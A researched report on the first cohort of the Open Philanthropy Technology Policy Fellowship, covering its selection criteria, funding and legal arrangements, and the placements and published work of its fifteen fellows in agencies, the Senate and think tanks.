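# The first cohorts of the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship and their placements

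## How the fellowship worked and who was selected first

The Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship trained people for US policy work on artificial intelligence (AI) and biosecurity and paid for them to work full time in Washington, D.C. Biosecurity means preventing and responding to dangerous disease outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. The foundation Open Philanthropy started the program in 2021. The first cohort of 15 people went to work in 2022 at federal agencies, Senate offices and think tanks. A second cohort of 20 applied in 2022, while the program still had its original name, but by the time they started in 2023 it had moved to a new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service (Horizon).

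Open Philanthropy looks for causes where it thinks money will do the most good and directs donors' funds to them. Most of those funds have come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, whose charitable foundation is Good Ventures. In November 2025 the organization changed its name to Coefficient Giving. It said then that it had given more than $4 billion since 2014 to causes ranging from global health to farm animal welfare (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

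### Why the foundation wanted people in Washington

Open Philanthropy's work on AI and biosecurity was part of its longtermist giving, which rested on the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the foundation's grants on AI governance (the laws, norms and institutions that influence how AI affects society), has given the fullest account of the thinking behind the AI work.

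In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Muehlhauser took inspiration from philanthropy's work on nuclear security in 1991. As the Soviet Union broke apart, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on nuclear proliferation. Its report on the Soviet arsenal reached Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who then introduced the law that funded the dismantling of thousands of warheads. Muehlhauser hoped philanthropy could also reduce the risk of catastrophe from "transformative AI", which he defined as software that changes the world's course at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

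But he did not know which policies to back. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might lower the risk, or it might raise it by favoring countries with weaker safety standards. He could not tell whether achieving many such goals would be good or bad in the long run. He also guessed, in a second essay, *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), that only a few thousand people in the world would call themselves primarily longtermist, and that far fewer had the skills for AI governance. So he advised sympathetic readers to build credibility over years of service and be in position when the big decisions came. If a decisive period for AI arrived before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060, with technology and national security officials in the US, China and a few other places making many of the important choices. He wrote that readers drawn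 to US policy should consider the fellowship.

These were his personal views, but they explain why a foundation without a settled policy agenda would spend money on policy staff. Open Philanthropy's stated purpose on the program page was to let people gain experience of policy work and find out whether it suited them, because government policy would shape these technologies.

Remco Zwetsloot, the political scientist who ran the first round and later co-founded Horizon, got the idea from recruiting in 2019 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank funded mainly by Open Philanthropy. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that he had met people who knew the technology very well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and he had few training programs to send them to. Zwetsloot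 had no nonprofit of his own yet, so Open Philanthropy agreed to house the project on a trial basis.

The model was already common in Washington. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) places scientists in federal agencies and Congress, TechCongress places technologists in Congress, and the Scoville Fellowship places early-career people in think tanks. Open Philanthropy named these as partial models, along with fellowships from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and the Council on Foreign Relations. It described each as covering one or two kinds of employer, while the new program covered federal agencies, Congress and think tanks.

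### The 2021 call

Applications opened by late July 2021 and closed on September 15. Applicants chose among three tracks based on the kind of host organization they wanted to work for.

Executive branch fellows would do research, write policy documents, brief officials and help agencies coordinate. Congressional fellows would join a member's personal office or a committee's staff, where they might draft legislation or prepare hearings, usually on many subjects. The think tank track was for people who could run research projects and publish. It also had an entry-level category, the junior fellow, for recent graduates who would assist with research, organize events and write short pieces.

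Everyone except the junior fellows needed several years of experience. Open Philanthropy strongly preferred a graduate degree for executive branch placements and a PhD or similar for think tank placements, though it called its guidelines loose. It would not sponsor visas. Permanent residents could apply, but it warned them that they might not be eligible for posts that require a security clearance.

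Applicants had to submit a CV, a transcript, a personal statement of up to 700 words, a 500-word essay proposing a policy, and a shorter statement of motivation explaining how their interests and plans aligned with Open Philanthropy's goals. Applicants to the think tank track also had to submit a writing sample.

The selection criteria also used the word "alignment." *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship!* (2021), an announcement on an online forum for effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), listed "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities" first, then evidence of fit for policy work, and then some expertise in emerging technology.

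The organizers interpreted relevant experience broadly. A professional's work in health technology could count, and for a junior fellow a good term paper might be enough. They gave more weight to fit than to knowledge because they thought it was fairly easy to teach someone how congressional committees work, but harder to change their personality or ability to communicate. They wanted people who could write and speak for very different audiences and get along with colleagues they disagreed with.

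The first selection criterion listed was a preference for applicants who shared Open Philanthropy's priorities. In a footnote to the announcement, Open Philanthropy welcomed applicants who had never worked on longtermist causes, as long as they wanted to work on related issues in future. The program page, which a general applicant would have found first, mentioned only the "long-term societal impacts" of technology. Two years later, spokespeople for Open Philanthropy and Horizon told Politico, for its report *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), that neither group screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. That can be consistent with the listed preference, because preferring people who share a funder's priorities is looser than testing their beliefs.

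It is less clear who applied these criteria. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, told Politico that the foundation took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, and that Horizon's founders did this work as consultants. Zwetsloot likewise says he ran the project independently. Both were speaking during a public argument about the foundation's influence. On the 2021 program page, Open Philanthropy told applicants only that "outside advisors" would help review their applications.

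### Training, matching and placement

The organizers planned to choose the cohort in November and December 2021. Those selected would be finalists, not yet fellows. They would get a place in a training course and help finding a host, and any finalist who didn't find a host in the time allowed would leave the program.

For the executive branch and think tank tracks, training took about seven hours a week for eight weeks in early 2022. Participants did the readings and attended talks remotely, and met for one weekend in Washington. The course covered policy writing and analysis, how government works, and how to find a suitable office. Participants could keep their jobs or stay in their degree programs during the training.

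The congressional track moved faster. Its participants relocated to Washington for three weeks of full-time training with a partner institution, and then had three weeks to find an office. Their pay began with the training because they had to give up other work.

Finalists on the other two tracks had two months to match with a host. The organizers introduced them to current and former staff at possible hosts, commented on their writing samples, coached them for interviews and put them in touch with hiring managers. The host made the final decision. Open Philanthropy expected few finalists to go unmatched, partly because comparable programs had more demand than they could meet. TechCongress had received seven placement offers for each fellow it selected in 2020, and in 2019 about 100 congressional offices had shown interest in 30 AAAS fellows. Open Philanthropy reported in the second-round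 version of its program page, *Technology Policy Fellowship*, that all 15 finalists had found a placement.

Fellows worked full time for their host organizations. Placements initially lasted 12 months, or six for junior fellows, and could double in length if the fellow, the host and Open Philanthropy all agreed. The program also provided mentoring, career advice and regular cohort meetings with senior policy figures. The organizers hoped that some fellows would stay in policy, and thought the experience would still be useful to those who left for technology companies or effective altruist organizations.

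### What it cost and who paid

Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the 2022 cohort, or about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows, in an award dated January 2022. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists the same date and amount in its grants database under *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*.

This figure is not a salary, because the total includes grants to some host organizations and other program costs. Open Philanthropy published neither a breakdown of the total nor the salaries for the first round. On its 2021 page, it promised "competitive" pay that would vary with category and experience, and money toward health care, relocation and professional development.

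Specific amounts appear only in the second round: $105,000 for fellows and $70,000 for junior fellows, with $15,000 a year for health care, $3,000 for relocation and up to $3,000 a year for professional development. At those rates, a full year for the first cohort's 11 fellows and four junior fellows would have cost about $1.75 million, roughly 60 percent of the grant. The rest would have had to cover training, staff, grants to hosts and any extensions.

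The foundation planned to pay some fellows directly, through a scholarship grant, and others through a think tank or partner organization, depending mainly on what the host required. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows on Capitol Hill or in the federal government, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Lazzaro (2023) repeated the point in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*.

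The Act allows employees of state and local governments, universities and certain nonprofits to work temporarily in a federal agency. According to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, a guide from the Office of Personnel Management, an assignment can last two years, with a possible extension of two more. The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost. People on these assignments are subject to federal conflict-of-interest law, so they may not take part in a matter in which they or their organization have a financial interest. Agencies seem to use the arrangement sparingly. *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), a Government Accountability Office report, examined four agencies, including the Department of Defense, and found that outside participants made up less than 1 percent of the civilian workforce at each.

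The fellowship fits this law awkwardly. OPM requires an outside employee to have spent at least 90 days in a career position with the sending organization, which is hard to reconcile with a scholarship grant to an individual. It also tells agencies not to use the program to help people change careers, and the fellowship was largely meant to help people start new ones. OPM's guide describes assignments to federal agencies, which more clearly covers a fellow at the Department of Defense than one in a senator's office. Open Philanthropy did not mention the Act on its program page. The press accounts may be right for some of the placements, but they probably make the legal basis sound simpler than it was.

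### The first cohort

Open Philanthropy announced the 15 fellows as their placements were starting, in the summer of 2022.

| Fellow | Subject | Track | Host organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa Einstein | AI | Executive branch | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency |
| Jess Rogers | Biosecurity | Executive branch | Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy |
| Katarina Watney | Biosecurity | Executive branch | Department of Health and Human Services (Coordination Operations and Response Element) |
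| Max Katz | AI | Congress | Office of Senator Martin Heinrich |
| Julia Pan | AI | Congress | Senate Commerce Subcommittee on Space and Science |
| Aurelia Attal-Juncqua | Biosecurity | Think tank | Center for Health Security |
| Di Cooke | AI | Think tank | Center for Strategic and International Studies |
| Krystal Jackson | AI | Think tank (junior) | Center for Security and Emerging Technology |
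| Joseph Keller | AI | Think tank | Brookings Institution |
| Shayna Korol | Biosecurity | Think tank (junior) | Nuclear Threat Initiative |
| Matt O'Shaughnessy | AI | Think tank | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace |
| Jassi Pannu | Biosecurity | Think tank | Center for Health Security |
| Hadrien Pouget | AI | Think tank (junior) | Carnegie Endowment for International Peace |
| Siddarth Srinivasan | AI | Think tank | Brookings Institution |
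| Michael Yang | AI | Think tank (junior) | Center for Democracy and Technology |

Ten fellows worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Ten of the 15 went to think tanks, including all four junior fellows, while three went to the executive branch and two to the Senate. Both Senate fellows worked on AI, and two of the three in the executive branch worked on biosecurity. Twelve organizations hosted fellows, with Brookings, Carnegie and the Center for Health Security each taking two.

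The fellows had varied backgrounds. Katz had helped the Department of Energy use its supercomputers while working for the chipmaker NVIDIA, and still did research in astrophysics. Einstein had taught physics in Guinea with the Peace Corps and danced professionally. Others included a resident physician, a lawyer specializing in nonproliferation and a health journalist. Three held PhDs and three more were working on doctorates. Open Philanthropy had expected most fellows to have no policy experience, but at least six of the 15 had already worked in or close to US policy. Rogers had held a position at the State Department, for instance, Keller had been an AAAS fellow at the National Science Foundation, and Jackson had already done a fellowship at the think tank that now hosted her.

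The published biographies give only limited evidence about alignment. Three fellows had been at research groups concerned with existential or long-term risks: Cooke at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Pannu at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Pouget at the Center on Long-Term Risk. The other twelve biographies mention no such group, but a paragraph about someone's career is weak evidence of their beliefs.

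## Fellows in federal agencies and the Senate

Of the five fellows who went into government, Lisa Einstein has the fullest public record, because her placement led to a senior federal job that the press covered. Much less is public about the other four, and two press accounts of fellows' work in government don't name the fellow.

### Lisa Einstein at CISA

In 2022, Einstein joined the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA leads the defense of the federal government's civilian computer networks. It also helps the operators of power grids, water systems, banks and other critical infrastructure protect themselves from attack.

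Einstein came from Stanford, where she was the first student to earn master's degrees in both computer science and international policy, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies' *Lisa Einstein to Lead Artificial Intelligence Efforts*. She had helped build the first speech recognition models for three West African languages. In 2021 she was on a team of Stanford students and alumni that helped Afghans at risk from the Taliban leave the country.

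Her first post was executive director of the Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts from government and industry who, according to CISA, advise the agency's director on national cyber defense. In 2023 she also became CISA's senior adviser for AI, and she led its AI work from then on.

CISA was already using AI to analyze threat intelligence, process reports of security flaws and reverse-engineer malware. As adviser, Einstein worked on the AI Roadmap, a plan for the whole agency. According to *Lisa Einstein*, a profile on the website govCDOiq, the plan had three aims: to use AI to improve CISA's own cybersecurity work, to protect AI systems from attack, and to reduce the risk of people using AI to attack critical infrastructure.

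Accounts differ on how much she contributed to the roadmap. The govCDOiq profile and Stanford HAI's *Lisa Einstein* both credit her with leading its development and implementation. Their wording is nearly identical and probably comes from a single official biography, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmation. Axios' *CISA names first-ever chief AI officer* says more modestly that she "helped craft" it, and FedScoop's *CISA names Lisa Einstein as its first chief AI officer* credits her with "a central role".

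Axios described two other projects. Einstein helped run the first tabletop exercise on AI between the government and private companies. Participants in a tabletop exercise talk through their response to an imagined emergency. She also led a trial of AI tools that search software for vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers in. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had required the trial, and CISA sent the results to the White House the week of her promotion.

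In August 2024, CISA promoted Einstein to be its first chief AI officer. Biden's order required many agencies to appoint one, but CISA was among the few it did not cover. Einstein told Axios that the agency was creating the post to "institutionalize our work". She was to set up an office to work out how CISA and infrastructure operators could best use AI.

CISA did not mention the fellowship in its announcement, and no public source gives the date she moved from fellow to federal employee. Under the program's rules, a fellowship like hers could last two years at most, so one that began in the summer of 2022 had to end by about the time of her promotion. She was still a probationary employee when she left in early 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA's chief AI officer resigned last month* (2025). Federal probation usually lasts one or two years after an appointment, so she probably became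 a federal employee in 2023 or 2024.

Einstein resigned in February 2025, during the Trump administration's mass layoffs of federal workers, including many probationary employees, who are easier to dismiss than others. A person familiar with the matter told Nextgov/FCW that she left by choice. She had turned down a deferred resignation, which let federal employees stop working but stay on the payroll for some months. CISA had been hiring about five more people for her team until the layoffs and a federal hiring freeze stopped the hiring. The agency would not discuss her departure but said it still had experts working on AI.

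CISA had still not replaced her as chief AI officer in May 2026, when Axios published *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, so only one person had held the job, for about six months. The agency had lost about a third of its workforce since the start of 2025. It also was not among the agencies that got early access to Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that officials feared would make cyberattacks much more powerful. Given the scale of the cuts, the vacancy probably reflects the agency's general decline more than any judgment of her work.

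CNAS's *Lisa Einstein* and the French-American Foundation's *Lisa Einstein*, both biographies written after Einstein left CISA, say she advises research at the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory, which she already did part-time while at CISA. Neither lists a new full-time employer.

### Who employed the executive branch fellows

To work at an agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a fellow needed an outside employer, which a scholarship grant did not provide. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington nonprofit that works on science and security policy, appears to have been that employer for the three executive branch fellows. Their biographies show that all three had positions there.

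The clearest evidence concerns Jess Rogers, the treaty lawyer who went to the Department of Defense. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Jessica Rogers* describes her as an Impact Fellow at FAS who was preparing for an assignment under the Act, in the same policy office where Open Philanthropy placed her. So FAS was apparently going to lend her to the Pentagon.

The Bulletin's biography calls this preparatory period at FAS a "residency". That would help explain how she could meet the 90-day rule for such assignments, though it is less clear that a fellow's job would count as a career position.

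Katarina Watney, who went to the Department of Health and Human Services, was also an Impact Fellow, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Katarina Watney*. Einstein's title was Staff Fellow. The govCDOiq profile lists that post without dates, and GovConWire took it from her LinkedIn page for *CISA Names Lisa Einstein as Chief AI Officer*.

The timing suggests that these positions were part of the fellowship rather than separate, earlier jobs. According to the biographies Open Philanthropy published in 2022, Rogers went directly from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to her placement, and Watney directly from CRDF Global, a nonprofit that runs security training abroad. Einstein was studying at Stanford beforehand. None of the three biographies includes a job at FAS. The arrangement would also fit Open Philanthropy's plan to pay some fellows through a partner organization.

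FAS was therefore very probably the formal employer of Rogers during her fellowship, and probably of Watney and Einstein too, though no document confirms this outright. None of the FAS biographies names Open Philanthropy as the funder, so a reader of Rogers's FAS page could not have learned from it that a foundation with its own interest in biosecurity had selected her for the placement.

### Jess Rogers at the Department of Defense

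The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy advises the Secretary of Defense on strategy and on relations with other countries. It is also responsible for policy on countering nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, Rogers' specialty. At the Pacific Northwest laboratory she had led training projects abroad for three federal departments. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Jess Rogers*, she was also interested in how new technologies affect strategic stability, or how far rival powers can avoid being pushed into war. She chaired a group on space law at the American Society of International Law.

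The public record, including her biographies, does not show which part of the office she joined, what she worked on or where she went afterward. This gap does not suggest that the placement went badly, because staff in that office write mostly for officials inside the department, and much of what they write is classified.

### Katarina Watney and the COVID test program

The health department set up Watney's office, the Coordination Operations and Response Element (H-CORE), around the start of 2022 to continue the government's work on COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. The department had previously run that work jointly with the Department of Defense. Watney had a master's degree in public health and had spent much of her career on programs to reduce biological, chemical and nuclear threats, partly as a government contractor.

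Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the first round of the fellowship, probably referred to her in November 2023, when The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked him for highlights of the fellowship's first year. He described a fellow who had helped run the health department's program of free at-home COVID tests and masks. He said the fellow had filled "a really critical role" in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff.

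Zwetsloot did not name the fellow. The description fits Watney well, because she was the only member of the first cohort at the health department and her office was new and worked on COVID. This is an inference, since no second source connects her to the tests and masks. Zwetsloot was also promoting his fellowship, and he did not detail what the fellow did or how much the tests and masks program depended on that work.

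If the fellow was Watney, she worked on an emergency distribution program for a disease already in circulation, not on the catastrophic future pandemics that most concerned Open Philanthropy. The experience would still have been useful for someone planning a career in biosecurity, since a response to a worse outbreak would also depend on getting supplies to people quickly. FAS's short page on Watney lists no later job and does not cover her time at H-CORE.

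### How the Senate fellows trained

Max Katz and Julia Pan reached the Senate by a different route. Open Philanthropy planned to train its congressional fellows with an unnamed "institutional partner" that, it said, had trained dozens of people and found placements for all of them. Training would take place in January 2022, or in June for those who could not start earlier.

This sounds like TechCongress, one of the programs the fellowship was modeled on. TechCongress had one class of fellows at the beginning of 2022 and another in June. It was also small enough that "dozens" could describe all its past trainees, while the AAAS program was too large.

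But neither Katz nor Pan was a TechCongress fellow in the usual sense. TechCongress published the placements of both classes in lists titled *Where They're Serving*. The first has ten names and the June list has nine, but neither includes Katz or Pan. They could have attended the training as guests funded by Open Philanthropy, without joining the program. Something similar seems to have happened later, since TechCongress' account of the 2026 orientation includes a photograph of its fellows touring Capitol Hill with Horizon's. For 2022, though, this explanation is only a good guess.

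### Max Katz in Senator Heinrich's office

Katz worked for Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, on technology and energy. He also supported the Senate AI Caucus, which Heinrich founded in 2019 with Rob Portman, a Republican from Ohio. A caucus is an informal group of members with a shared interest and cannot pass legislation. According to its own *Artificial Intelligence Caucus*, the Senate AI Caucus holds regular discussions to help senators and their staff understand developments in AI, and works on policy that balances the technology's risks and rewards. Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, later replaced Portman as co-chair.

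Katz's earlier work with the Department of Energy suited the job, since two of the department's large national laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, are in New Mexico.

Julie Lin, a TechCongress fellow in the June 2022 class, also joined Heinrich's office, to work on subjects that included the use and ethics of AI, automation and data privacy. The senator probably had two outside fellows working on technology for a time. That makes it harder to credit any particular piece of the office's AI work to Katz, and no public source does so.

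By the fall of 2023, Heinrich was one of three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation. Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Heinrich had a Horizon fellow working on AI. A spokesperson said that the senator decided his own policy and that the fellow always worked under senior aides. Politico did not name the fellow in that passage. It could have been Katz, in a second year, or a member of the second cohort who had taken over from him.

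Katz's later career is undocumented in the official pages and press coverage of the fellowship.

### Julia Pan at the Senate Commerce Committee

Pan joined the staff of the Senate Commerce Committee's Subcommittee on Space and Science. She had worked at Dcode, a company that helps technology startups sell to the federal government, and as a paralegal on consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. She had also researched AI ethics at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

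A personal office like Heinrich's serves one senator, while committee staff prepare legislation and hearings for all of one party's members on the committee. According to Axios' *Democratic AI staffers to watch* (2023), the subcommittee's staff worked on two agencies important to AI: the National Science Foundation, which funds research, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. Richard-Duane Chambers, who led the subcommittee's staff, had helped negotiate and draft the CHIPS and Science Act. That law, signed in August 2022, subsidized computer chip manufacturing in the United States and authorized more spending on scientific research, including AI research.

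The Senate Commerce Committee hired one of the program's fellows permanently. A committee aide told Politico in 2023 that its AI fellow had worked largely on CHIPS and Science Act policy and had since become a full-time employee. The aide did not name the fellow, but Pan is by far the most likely person. She was the only member of the first cohort placed with the committee, and the act was a large part of her subcommittee's work. A member of the second cohort would have had only a few months in 2023 to do that work and be hired. TechCongress also had a fellow at the committee, Dev Jhaveri, but he worked on privacy and consumer protection for a different subcommittee.

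Still, no second source names Pan as the person hired, so this match is also an inference. It is also unclear whether the fellow helped write the act. Open Philanthropy announced that its fellows were starting work in the summer of 2022, when Congress was about to pass the bill or already had. If Pan started then, most of her work on the act would have concerned how agencies carried it out.

In June 2023, Axios reported that Chambers was leaving the subcommittee's staff for NIST's chip research office and that the committee had not yet chosen a replacement. The vacancy might have made room for a fellow to stay on, but no source connects the two. Axios's list of key Democratic staff on AI included a fellow, the mathematician Courtney Gibbons, whom AAAS had placed with another Senate committee, but not Pan or Katz. Their absence suggests that neither was yet well known in AI policy a year after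 they started, but the list was short and reflected one outlet's choices, so it doesn't show that they had little influence. The public record of Pan's career ends with the committee's unnamed hire.

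## Fellows at think tanks

The ten think tank fellows worked at seven organizations. Three of the fellows worked on biosecurity and seven on AI. Researchers at think tanks publish under their own names, which makes their work easier to follow than that of the fellows in government. Di Cooke, Hadrien Pouget and Matt O'Shaughnessy are the best documented. Open Philanthropy's 2022 announcement gives the host programs and backgrounds of the other seven, but it came out too early to include anything they wrote as fellows.

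### Biosecurity

Aurelia Attal-Juncqua and Jassi Pannu went to the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University, which studies epidemics and how to prepare for them. Attal-Juncqua was already a part-time doctoral student in health security at the university. She had also worked for the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government on scientific questions, and done research for the World Health Organization in Geneva.

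Pannu was a resident physician at Stanford. She had consulted for the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense and was working on biotechnology policy as a fellow of the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank. In the same year she joined the Center for Health Security's fellowship for emerging leaders in biosecurity.

Shayna Korol, a junior fellow, joined the Nuclear Threat Initiative's biological program. Former senator Sam Nunn, whose work on Soviet warheads had impressed Luke Muehlhauser, co-founded the organization. Korol had reported on chronic and rare diseases for a health news company and helped build a database of how states responded to hunger during the pandemic. Her biography lists no jobs in biosecurity, so the placement was a way into the field for her.

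Work on ordinary outbreaks overlaps with preparing for the worst ones, as with the COVID test program, so present harms are harder to separate from catastrophic risks here than in AI.

### AI and international security

Cooke joined the International Security Program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) while finishing a doctorate at King's College London. At first she wrote mostly about defense. CSIS's *Di Cooke* lists a March 2023 article, written with two colleagues, on misjudged trust between soldiers and machines, and a July 2023 brief on AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States.

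Her largest project was an experiment on whether people can tell AI-generated media from real media. In *As Good As A Coin Toss*, Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,276 people in North America through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One group judged 96 images and 48 clips, and a second group judged another 48 clips. The images, half of them synthetic, showed faces, animals, food or landscapes. The clips lasted five or six seconds and featured someone speaking English or one of a dozen other languages.

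The researchers wanted conditions close to those of a social media feed. Participants scrolled through the items at about their normal browsing speed. Nobody told them how much of the material was fake or whether their answers were right. All the fakes were made with tools that were available to the public before 2024.

Participants were right 51.2 percent of the time, according to the journal version, *As Good as a Coin Toss*. Their accuracy was 49.4 percent on images, 50.7 percent on silent video, 53.7 percent on audio and 54.5 percent on video with sound. Only about one person in ten recognized the most convincing synthetic face as fake.

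The title's comparison to a coin toss overstates how well participants caught fakes, since a coin toss would have caught half. Participants correctly identified 64.6 percent of the authentic items but only 38.8 percent of those with synthetic content, because they tended to assume that whatever they saw was real. The comparison also doesn't quite fit video with sound, where participants had four options: all real, only the picture fake, only the sound fake, or both fake. Random guessing among those would be right a quarter of the time.

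Participants who said they were highly familiar with deepfakes (realistic AI fakes) scored 51.9 percent, almost the same as the 51.1 percent scored by those who said they were unfamiliar. Older people did worse than younger ones, especially when there was sound. People were also slightly worse at judging clips in a language they did not speak.

Other studies have had broadly similar results. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (2023) surveyed more than 3,000 people and found that average accuracy was below 50 percent for images and never above 60 percent for other media. Microsoft's *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* reported that more than 12,500 people judged images correctly 62 percent of the time. They did best on human portraits and struggled with landscapes, the reverse of what Cooke's team found.

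Results like these depend on which fakes the researchers choose, so Cooke's 51 percent is best taken as a rough figure for good fakes from 2023 or earlier. Her participants also had no captions or comments to go on and could not look up a source, as people ordinarily can. But image generators have improved since then. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper on fake legal evidence, cites research in which detection rates fell substantially for images from more advanced models. People relying on their eyes alone would probably do worse today.

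Cooke and her co-authors concluded that society needed defenses that do not rely on people spotting fakes, such as watermarks and records of where a file came from. As a simpler measure, they suggested that social media platforms stop muting videos at high risk of being deceptive, such as political clips before an election, because people judged videos more accurately with the sound on.

CSIS published the results for a policy audience in *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon*, a brief released days before the 2024 presidential election. It covers harms that were already happening, including fraud, sexual images made without consent, espionage and foreign propaganda. One example is a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon, which briefly moved the stock market in May 2023. Its claims about political falsehoods are more cautious, because editing a real video or sharing it out of context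 still worked well and was easy without AI.

In May 2024, CSIS still described Cooke as a Horizon fellow in *The Murky World of Deepfakes*, its podcast episode with her and McInnis. Horizon had taken over the fellowship by then, so she had apparently extended her placement into a second year. Cooke and colleagues published the experiment in *Communications of the ACM* in 2025.

She is now a non-resident adjunct fellow at CSIS and an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group where she was once a fellow. According to CSIS, she has advised on several AI bills in Congress. She also wrote a framework for checking AI systems at the UK Ministry of Defence, which influenced the ministry's later policy. CSIS does not name the bills or give dates for the ministry job. Her listed interests now include the security implications of "extreme AI threats", a topic closer to Open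 Philanthropy's original concern than her work on deepfakes.

The other fellow in this area, Krystal Jackson, was a junior fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in its CyberAI project, which studies how AI affects computer security. She had a master's degree in information security policy from Carnegie Mellon, had worked on bias in AI at the Census Bureau, and had been an organizer for Data for Black Lives.

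### AI regulation and foreign policy

Pouget and O'Shaughnessy joined the Technology and International Affairs Program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Both had technical training. O'Shaughnessy had just finished a PhD in machine learning at Georgia Tech, and Pouget had published papers on how to verify that AI systems work as intended.

O'Shaughnessy started with the question of what counts as AI. In 2017, New York City created a task force on its use of automated decisions, but the members could not agree on what an automated decision was. One city agency complained that the definition might include spreadsheet formulas. In *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, O'Shaughnessy (2022) used the episode to explain two choices lawmakers face. They can define AI by comparing it with human intelligence, so that the definition lasts as the technology changes, or by listing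 specific technical abilities, which is more precise but dates quickly. They must also decide whether to include simple statistical methods or only complex modern systems.

He advised regulators to start with a broad definition and narrow it only when they had to. In 2020, after school exams were canceled because of the pandemic, UK regulators used an algorithm to work out students' grades. It raised the same concerns about bias and secrecy as modern AI, and senior civil servants resigned over it. Because the method was decades old, a law that covered only the most advanced systems would not have applied to it.

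In January 2023, Pouget wrote his best-known article from the placement, about the European Union's AI Act, which was then still a proposal. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as accuracy and human oversight, but leaves the technical details to "harmonized standards", which are written by committees of experts from national standards bodies. The standards are voluntary, but they determine much of what the law means in practice. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law, while one that does not must usually prove that its own approach protects people at least as well.

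In *The EU’s AI Act Is Barreling Toward AI Standards*, Pouget (2023) argued that nobody knew how to write good standards for neural networks, the technology behind most recent progress in AI. These systems learn from data in ways their developers do not expect. One that seems to recognize an object in photographs may be recognizing the background instead. Testers can check only for the failures they think of, and users got ChatGPT to produce potentially dangerous content within hours, despite OpenAI's efforts to prevent it.

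He also did not think human oversight would solve the problem, because the tools for explaining a network's decisions were unreliable. Researchers had shown that two of the best-known tools could make an untrustworthy system look sound. A standard could not force engineers to use good methods, because none existed.

Pouget described three possible outcomes. The standards bodies could write weak standards that let dangerous systems onto the market. He thought this was the most likely result if the EU left the work entirely to them, because industry has a large role in their work. They could also write vague standards or fail to finish any in time, and national authorities would then have to judge products case by case. Or the EU could accept that some systems could not meet its requirements and keep them off the market, even if that meant using simpler, less powerful AI for a while. Pouget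 leaned toward this last option, though he thought existing tools might be good enough for narrow, low-risk uses.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who had co-written an earlier paper on ethical standards for AI, called the article "terrific" in *More Skeptical About Standards (and value-aligned design and AI non-exceptionalism)* (2023).

The EU adopted the Act in 2024. The standards were due in August 2025, but the European standards bodies moved the date to 2026, according to Smith, who chairs an industry group on AI quality. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's AI standard setters face hard balancing act with disappointment in sight* that the standards might not cover all of the Act's rules even if they arrived in time. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters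 Into Force*.

Pouget was right that the standards would be a serious problem, but the delay does not prove that he was right about the cause. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes disputes among the experts over working methods, governance and who could take part. Such disputes could delay standards for a much simpler technology. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* gives better support for Pouget's technical argument, pointing out that the most accurate and secure system may be one that people cannot effectively oversee. The Act requires accuracy, security and effective human oversight, and leaves the conflict between them to be resolved in the standards.

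In *Reconciling the U.S. Approach to AI*, published in May 2023, the two fellows argued that their own country had an AI policy, but a scattered one (Pouget and O'Shaughnessy, 2023). Congress had funded research and told agencies to build expertise, while mostly avoiding rules for private companies. The White House had published a nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. That left agencies to apply old laws to new technology, as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission was doing with AI in hiring. Even the government's own use of AI lacked clear rules, because the White House budget office was more than a year late with guidance that a 2020 law required. The fellows doubted that Congress would soon pass anything as broad as the EU's AI Act.

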